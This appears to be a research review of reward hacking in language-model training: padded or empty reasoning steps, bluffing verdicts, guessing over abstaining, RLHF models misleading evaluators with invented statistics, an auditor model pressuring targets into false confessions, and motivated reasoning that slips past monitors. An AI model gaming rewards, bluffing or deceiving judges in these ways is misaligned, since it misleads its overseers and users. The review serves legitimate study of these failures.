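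Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a reward for right answers plus the sum of its step scores, and it did worse than a model rewarded for right answers alone. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then kept adding empty ones until its total reached 146.42. Some of the empty steps scored only 0.12, but every positive score raised the total. Later in training, steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

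Two changes to the reward stabilised training. One replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps that score above η add nothing to the total reward. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most terms cancel in the sum.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed most reward hacking of this kind to summing the step scores, and used the lowest score instead. With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The scorer had rated planning more highly than calculation, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the lowest score, the average rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% reached when rewards came from checking answers.

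However, these scores come from the best saved version of each model. By step 270, the model trained on minimum scores had begun to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect that no solution follows. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone.

Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the mixed reward's lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% compared with 60% for either reward alone. On the other four, it was less than a point ahead. It also had the highest average with two other starting models, by two to four points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the 53.3% average suggests.

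Rahman and colleagues tried an average. Their scorer explains its judgement of each step and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. One version of the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict)

and it led to step inflation. The model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on. Both solutions reach the right answer, but the longer one gives whole steps to remarks about needing to understand the problem. It also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before ruling it out.

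Padding raises an attempt's score only slightly, but GRPO can magnify the difference. If the scorer marks one step wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 adds only about 0.01. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, and when every attempt gets the same verdict, the scores differ only in the share of correct steps. Dividing by that small spread turns even a difference of 0.01 into an advantage of ordinary size.

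A different formula, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. The model began putting its whole solution into a single step. Under this formula, twenty correct steps earn 0.05 each and one correct step earns 1, so the totals are equal. But the formula also compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group, which is 2/21, or about 0.095, if the group contains one solution of each kind. The single step is far above that average and each of the twenty is below it, so training favours the single step even though all the steps are correct.

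*Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports similar merging in a model that lost reward for using more steps than necessary. Such formulas are easy to exploit because the policy's output determines where each step ends.

In the most damaging hack in *ScalePRM*, the model attempted the given problem, then added an easier one and solved that correctly. In one case, asked how many minutes a walk would take, it answered 2.5, a walking speed, instead of 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full reward. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. The same hack appeared after about 400 training steps with a scorer that judged only the outcome, so scoring each reasoning step was not the cause. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it prevented the hack.

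Padding also appears when the "steps" are criticisms. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses and explain their choice. They found that 20–30% of right choices came with flawed critiques, so they added a reward for matching criticisms that people had made. When this reward was based on recall, the models produced too many criticisms. Balancing recall with precision helped at first, but late in training the models repeated the same criticism over and over, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for right choices fell. The researchers then instructed the model that scored the match to check for repetition first.

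### What step scorers respond to

No way of combining scores helps much if the scores are wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited solutions and measured how the scores from two publicly available step scorers changed. Skywork's scorer estimates the chance of success, and Qwen's looks for the first error. The table shows the average change in score for each type of edit. Rephrasing should not change either scorer's score, but the other edits should change it a lot.

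| Change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Qwen scorer detects many local errors but barely responds when the question is missing. The Skywork scorer responds weakly to most of the changes. Tiwari and colleagues also write that Skywork reliably detects unrelated questions and Qwen largely doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.

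They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with step scores as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to give the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because the reward was the minimum step score, a reply that made no mathematical claim, and so contained no error, could score perfectly. The Qwen scorer had earlier resisted a search for token strings that would raise its scores on flawed solutions, but that did not make it safe to use as a reward.

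To find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395). Rephrasing had made almost no difference to the scores of ordinary solutions, though that test used the larger Skywork scorer. The policy may have learned to exploit stylistic weaknesses in the scorer that a test on ordinary text would miss. The other 57% of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

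The policy was too weak for the AIME to begin with, so it produced few sound derivations for training to reinforce and had little accuracy to lose. The experiment is strong evidence that step scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a capable model.

DeepSeek had already decided against step scoring for R1. Its researchers listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts in the original R1 paper. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling could not scale. They also considered reward hacking inevitable with a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer in response would have taken more computing power and complicated training. They still thought such models useful for ranking finished answers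 and guiding searches.

Training against a learned step scorer probably doesn't make reward hacking inevitable. With the format rules in place, Rahman and colleagues trained a policy using only the final verdict of their step-checking model as the reward, and it averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. A policy rewarded for matching the answer key averaged 43.9%. The lead holds when each model attempts every problem 16 times, so luck on a single attempt doesn't explain it. A learned scorer might beat a perfect answer key because it rejects some right answers with unsound steps, but these benchmarks measure only final answers, so they can't confirm that.

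Developers can also limit how step scores are used. Liu and colleagues describe PAPO, a method that uses step scores only to compare attempts that already have the right answer, so an empty reply gains nothing from them. The method also restores a learning signal when every attempt is right.

### Grading whole proofs

Step scores can miss an argument whose individual steps look fine but which doesn't prove the claim. A grader that reads the whole proof can catch this without an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from small errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader, which they call a verifier, listed the problems it found and gave a score s′. If it used the right format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians'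 score.

This reward had the same weakness as an outcome reward, because a verifier given a flawed proof could invent an error, give the right low score and still receive full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by this check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

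They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. An earlier version had tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so the new reward also covered self-assessment:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-critique)

If the critique is otherwise good, a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 when the model rates it as worthless and 0 when the model rates it as perfect. A half-right proof receives 0.62 if the model rates it accurately and at most 0.50 if the model rates it as perfect. Only a correct proof that the model rates as correct receives 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for finding a mistake, and a still higher one for fixing it.

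A fixed verifier would fall behind as the proofs improved, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining their verifier on new proofs. They labelled these proofs by running many independent checks and confirming the errors those checks reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a large amount of computation for each. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They are good evidence that training against a learned grader can produce valid arguments, although they don't show how much the reward contributed.

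Grading the whole proof can catch an invalid argument that reaches the right answer, but only if the grader can detect the error. The proof writer was initialised from the verifier's parameters, so the two may miss the same kinds of error. If neither can detect a certain kind, repeating the check 64 times won't help.

### Formal proof checkers

Formal proof checkers remove the need for a grader's judgement. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously checked results. Google DeepMind used the result of Lean's check as the reward when training AlphaProof, which solved three of the six Olympiad problems in 2024. Developers still have to reject proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. With those precautions, confident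 wording and padding don't increase the reward, and a proof with an invalid step gets no reward, however plausible the step looks.

Lean checks only the proof the model submits. The chain of thought before the proof can still be muddled, unreadable or irrelevant, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone types 16/64 = 1/4 into Lean without specifying a number type, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Both sides equal 0, so the statement is true, but 16/64 = 1/5 is true for the same reason. If a translator accidentally gives a theorem contradictory assumptions, a model can prove any conclusion from them.

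A mistranslated theorem may do little harm in training, since the model still has to write a valid proof of something. The danger is greater when the same model translates the question and earns reward for proving its own version, because it can then choose a version that is trivially true. To prevent this, a person or another model has to compare the formal statement with the original question. If a model does it, the reward again depends on a learned judge, but that judge has to check only the statement instead of the whole proof.

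## Rewards that pay for guessing

A model trained against a proof checker gets no reward for a wrong proof or for admitting that it can't find one. Answer checkers and software tests usually work the same way. Since a wrong answer gets the same reward as "I don't know", guessing never lowers the model's reward and sometimes raises it.

Suppose a model's candidate answer is right with probability c. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, answering earns c on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever c is above 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that under such grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer, and they argue that this is why models keep producing confident falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer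 only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies this argument mainly to benchmarks, which developers use to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Outcome rewards have the same form and affect the model more directly. If six of the eight attempts in a GRPO group abstain, one guesses wrong and one guesses right, the average reward is 0.125. The right guess then has an advantage of +0.875, while the six abstentions and the wrong guess each have −0.125.

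If every guess in the group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and nothing changes. A model could therefore keep abstaining on questions it never gets right, unless the habit of guessing carries over from other questions.

### What happens to "I don't know" during training

The habit of guessing seems to carry over to questions that can't be answered. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems that all had answers. They then tested the models on three sets of questions with no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary fact. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. None of the four trained models abstained on more than 16% of any set.

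In one example, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem specified that the integers start at 1, but the altered version doesn't. To get an answer, the trained model made up the assumption that there were 18 integers, then correctly derived from it that the erased number was 37. But 69 integers starting at 1 fit equally well, with 7 erased.

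Other researchers report the same tendency. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining even as their accuracy rose. It also found that the RLVR stage made Tülu, an openly documented family of models, abstain on a smaller share of unanswerable questions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that RLVR makes models overconfident in their wrong answers. The pattern predates RLVR. OpenAI's measurements, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options were accurate after pretraining and less accurate after reinforcement learning.

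Shi and colleagues largely reversed the loss by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding "I don't know" only on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on AMC23. A 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

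This reward teaches a model to notice defective questions, but not to doubt its own answers. On a hard problem that does have an answer, "I don't know" still scores 0, while a guess might score 1. Shi and colleagues also found that the model abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but they didn't test it on answerable ones, so it may have become reluctant to answer factual questions in general.

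*DeclineCraft* (2026) shows why that check matters. It tested models that other developers had fine-tuned to abstain, though not specifically by reinforcement learning. One 3-billion-parameter model correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned model skipped.

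### Penalties for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining earns 0, an answer that is right with probability c earns c − (1 − c)L on average. This is positive when

c > L / (1 + L)

To make the model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

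| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 | Answer |

Giving 0.75 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive, because these are the earlier scores divided by 4, with 0.75 then added.

School exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that one model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by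 never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer.

They also had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Their scores imply that, when no penalty was stated, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have rejected the change.

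Several groups have used such penalties as training rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. A fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between answering and abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

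However, the formula describes a model that weighs each question separately, which a trained model may not do. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems with different penalties for wrong answers. At the start of training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering everything broke even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

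With penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. With a penalty of about 2.9, close to the penalty for t = 0.75, it still answered 94% of problems, because practice had raised its accuracy above the break-even point. It abstained on only 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight before training. Training had mostly taught it whether to answer in general, rather than which problems to answer.

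### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can also have the model state a probability with each answer and reward it for being accurate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the reward for a right answer with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer that is right with probability c, the average reward is

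c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q²

which is highest at q = c, where it equals c². If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. Better answers still earn more, because c² rises with c. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, since a model could write a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and score perfectly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that training only on calibration leads to degenerate solutions.

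It also reports better calibration than with abstention rewards, and argues that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard problems and so stop improving at them. The calibration comparison is somewhat unfair because the models trained with abstention rewards had never practised stating a probability.

Researchers disagree about how well accuracy and calibration can be trained together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that the two objectives may reinforce each other. Ma and colleagues argue that the objectives' gradients conflict, and they separate the two parts of training. Both could be right, since the calculation above shows which policy gets the highest reward, while Ma and colleagues analyze the updates during training. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify a more practical problem, which is that models that write their confidence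 as text end up using only a few different numbers. They train a differentiable measure of confidence instead, and report that their method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study rewards that give a model a fixed score for a claim that may be false, whereas abstention rewards give one for "I don't know", which may be true. Suppose a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because a function that passes them all might still fail on another input.

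Let the reward be b for "correct", r for a counterexample that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. When the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that earns b every time. An honest attempt earns pr on average, where p is the model's success rate at finding counterexamples. Honest attempts earn more on average than bluffing when pr/b is above 1.

Take p = 0.66 and r = 1. In a GRPO group with four bluffs and four attempts, the average advantages are half the difference between pr and b:

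| b | pr/b | Advantage of an attempt | Advantage of a bluff | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | +0.08 | −0.08 | Honest attempts |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | −0.07 | +0.07 | Bluffing |

This calculation leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right verdict, and rewarding it makes the model more inclined to say "correct" about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, one training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

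p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c) / (W_t · b)

Here h is the probability that the model calls a program buggy, W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones. A program therefore contributes to these sums only while the model's verdict on it is uncertain. The success rate p̃ is also weighted by h(1 − h), and c is the reward for the right verdict on a correct program minus the reward for the wrong one. The coupling s measures how much training on correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to the effect of training on other buggy programs.

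On the code task c equals b, so κ is s · W_o/W_t. For one 3-billion-parameter coding model, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and s was 0.89 before training, so κ was about 0.92. With that κ and p̃ = 0.66, the model would at first move towards bluffing even at b = 0.5, because p̃/b = 1.32 is less than 1 + κ = 1.92. Honesty would rise from the first step only if b were below about 0.34. But once the model settles on the right verdict for the correct programs, W_o shrinks, κ falls towards zero and the simple threshold applies.

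### The race and the lottery

Most of their experiments use logic puzzles instead of code because they can generate as many as they need and check every answer exactly. The model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It earns a reward of b for claiming that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. If it claims that the statement doesn't follow, it earns r only if it gives a complete and valid list of what does.

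Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven combinations of model and task, including the abstention runs. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts where bluffing is rewarded. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because the model's success rate rises during training. They describe what happens below the threshold as a race. Bluffs crowd out honest attempts, but the remaining attempts get better, and honesty recovers if they get good enough before they disappear.

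To test this explanation, they ran a control in which a lottery replaced the check. It paid r for an honest verdict with probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the supporting list was valid. Both rewards therefore had the same average payoff at the start, but the lottery paid nothing for improvement. These are the shares of honest verdicts at the end of training on the easier puzzles:

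| Starting pr/b | With the check | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |

At a ratio of 0.95, honest attempts had to succeed about 81% of the time to earn more reward than bluffing. With the check, the success rate rose from 77% to 86–87%. Nearly all the gain came from better attempts, not from attempting only easy puzzles, as the researchers found by comparing the model's attempts with the original model's on the same puzzles. This is strong evidence that the check itself saved these runs, since the lottery runs began with the same incentives.

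The check helps only near the threshold, so a developer who wants to reward honest attempts less should first train the model with a more generous reward. On harder puzzles, three runs at a ratio of 0.92 ended 20–47% honest. When Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, and then switched to the same b and r, it ended 78–82% honest.

### The early dip and the ceiling

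Runs that start just above the threshold first move towards bluffing, as κ predicts. On the easier puzzles, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then soon rose again. The drop was much larger on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to zero and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. A developer who checked this run after 30 steps would reasonably have concluded that the reward had failed.

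Training the coder only on buggy programs removed the dip, and after ten steps the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

Paying too much for honest attempts does similar damage. Above a certain ratio, the push to call buggy programs buggy outweighs the reward for calling correct ones correct. From measurements made before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this ceiling would be at a ratio of about 2.2. They trained the coder and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, on both sides of it, with one run for each ratio:

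| pr/b | Coder: buggy programs called buggy | Coder: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The test set had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so averaging the two columns gives the share of right verdicts. Even at a ratio of 2, that share was only two to four points higher than before training, close to sampling error. The payoffs mainly changed which verdict the models preferred and did little to improve their ability to tell buggy programs from correct ones.

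These results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for no more than 200 steps on puzzles, short Python functions and grade-school mathematics. The models in the puzzle and code experiments stated their verdict before justifying it, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length before they decide. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would move the threshold on the easier puzzles to roughly r = b, but they haven't tested this.

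### What a bluffing model still represents

A model that calls every program correct might have lost the ability to spot bugs, or it might still detect them but not report them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested which had happened on the easier puzzles using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning to detect whether a puzzle's statement follows from its rules, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing.

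Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it gave the same false verdict as the models on most of the puzzles where they were bluffing. So training had moved the models' activations towards the false verdict without erasing the difference between the two kinds of puzzle.

This suggests that a model that has learned to bluff can still represent the truth, and that its answers have degraded rather than its ability to work things out. However, the evidence covers only the verdict. A probe can find information that the model no longer uses, and this one does not show whether a collapsed model could still write the valid list that an honest answer requires.

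Work on unanswerable questions supports the same conclusion. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gives the example of a question that asks the price of a payphone call but omits the initial rate. Reasoning models often note in their chain of thought that information is missing, then answer anyway. The researchers trained a model on a single unanswerable question to imitate a copy of itself that had been instructed to abstain. Afterwards, it answered despite noting missing information almost ten times less often, while probes showed no change in its ability to detect such gaps. One example is unlikely to have taught the model to recognise unanswerable questions in general, so it could probably do so before the training.

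## Rewards given by human and model judges

When no program can check an answer, a person or another model has to judge it, and the judge can reward only what it notices. Human raters often have a few minutes per answer and lack the knowledge to judge it well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that raters overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses that are assertive, long or flattering. A reward model trained on their ratings inherits these weaknesses.

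Let c be the share of a model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. If approval earns 1, the average reward is

ct + (1 − c)f

Suppose the model gets 50% of answers right (c), and the judge approves 80% of right answers (t) and 40% of wrong ones (f), so it approves 60% overall. The model could raise this to 70% by getting 75% of answers right or, with no gain in accuracy, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that the judge approves 60% of them. At the starting values, each extra point of accuracy adds t − f = 0.4 points of approval, and each extra point of f adds 1 − c = 0.5. Persuasion therefore has the largest advantage over accuracy when the model is usually wrong and the judge can't easily tell, which is normal on hard questions. This advantage grows as f rises, because a higher f reduces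 the approval gained from accuracy.

### Persuasion without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They chose two tasks whose right answers they already knew. In one, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs.

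For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on ratings of similar arguments from people who had no time limit, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare replies from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. Because their raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

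They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
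| Questions, ChatbotArena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

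The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it produced statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them.

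In a control experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead of a judge's approval. Accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often, which supports the view that the original reward was to blame.

The models are very old, and three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to how a careful expert would judge a current model's work. In the printed examples, the model also states its choice before arguing for it, so the study shows that its justifications became less honest but can't show whether it became worse at working out the answer.

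### An auditor that manufactures findings

Later work found similar problems with model judges, including the weak rubric verifiers that credited medical responses with claims they never made. In a recent case from Anthropic, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions another model, the target, to find concerning behaviour. The auditor's job is mostly reasoning from evidence, as it has to decide what to try next and what it can conclude from the target's replies.

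Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and both failed. The first scored how concerning the findings were, with ordinary production models as targets. The second was a yes-or-no reward, with targets whose standing instructions included a hidden behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the concern score pressured its targets into confessions or failed outright, and the one trained on the yes-or-no reward became aggressive and manipulative.

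The concern score failed because most conversations with a production model turn up nothing alarming. An auditor that reports this accurately scores badly, but it can score well by pushing the target into saying something strange.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and this proved more robust. Subtracting a group average already turns separate scores into a kind of comparison, so the improvement probably comes from the judge seeing both investigations at once. An unsupported conclusion should be easier to spot next to an investigation that produced real evidence. This explanation is a guess, and the targets also changed when the concern score was replaced.

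Comparison alone did not keep false alarms down, because every target in the comparisons had something to hide, so an auditor that always alleged wrongdoing was never wrong. Similarly, the coding model in the previous section trained only on buggy programs and ended up calling every program buggy. Rosu and Wang found that they had to mix in benign targets, which made up half of each batch in their best configuration.

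After three passes through the training data, that auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms, and its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although no separate reward targeted realism. Rosu and Wang also sorted 81,000 transcripts by strategy and found that the best auditor had settled on controlled experiments, in which it varied the scenario and treated the target's replies as data instead of pressing for a confession. So a model judge can reward better investigation if the comparison and the mix of cases penalize unsupported claims.

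### Reasoning towards a rewarded conclusion

The auditor that reports a finding it never established starts from the conclusion. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which a reasoner who wants a particular outcome emphasises the considerations for it and plays down those against it.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish biased reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the chain of thought does not match how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought can accurately record a biased process.

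A judge that rewards persuasive arguments encourages motivated reasoning, but Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can favour it even when the reward does not evaluate the reasoning. Baum considers agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule.

Some invented numbers show how the incentive can reach the chain of thought. Suppose that breaking a rule always completes the task, for a reward of 1, and keeping the rule completes it 40% of the time. The monitor catches 20% of violations, and each one it catches costs 2. Breaking the rule then earns 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 on average, and keeping it earns 0.4. Now compare two habits of reasoning:

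| Habit | Ends in breaking the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the rule fairly | 30% | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 |
| Looks for reasons why the rule doesn't apply | 90% | 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

The second habit correlates with reward, so it becomes more common even though nobody has read the reasoning. If the monitor caught more than 30% of violations, breaking the rule would earn less than keeping it, and this habit would disappear. Fair weighing would not necessarily replace it, because a chain that always found some reason to keep the rule, however bad, would then score highest. Outcome rewards select for reasoning that reliably ends in the rewarded action, so when that action is always the same, reasoning that could reach a different conclusion is at a disadvantage.

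Howe and Carroll produced motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for always recommending one side of a choice, such as a small payoff now over a larger one later, or a safe option over a risky one. The model had to write its reasoning before its answer, but the reward did not target the content of the reasoning. After training, they told the model to follow a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

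The more training a model had received, the less often it obeyed the principles and the more strained its arguments that it was obeying them became. One model trained to take immediate payoffs was told to favour long-term benefit, but it took the money and explained that "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. The effect appeared whichever option training had rewarded, so it doesn't depend on the rewarded behaviour being harmful.

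Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated how motivated the reasoning in each chain of thought was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers rated 50 of the chains by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's.

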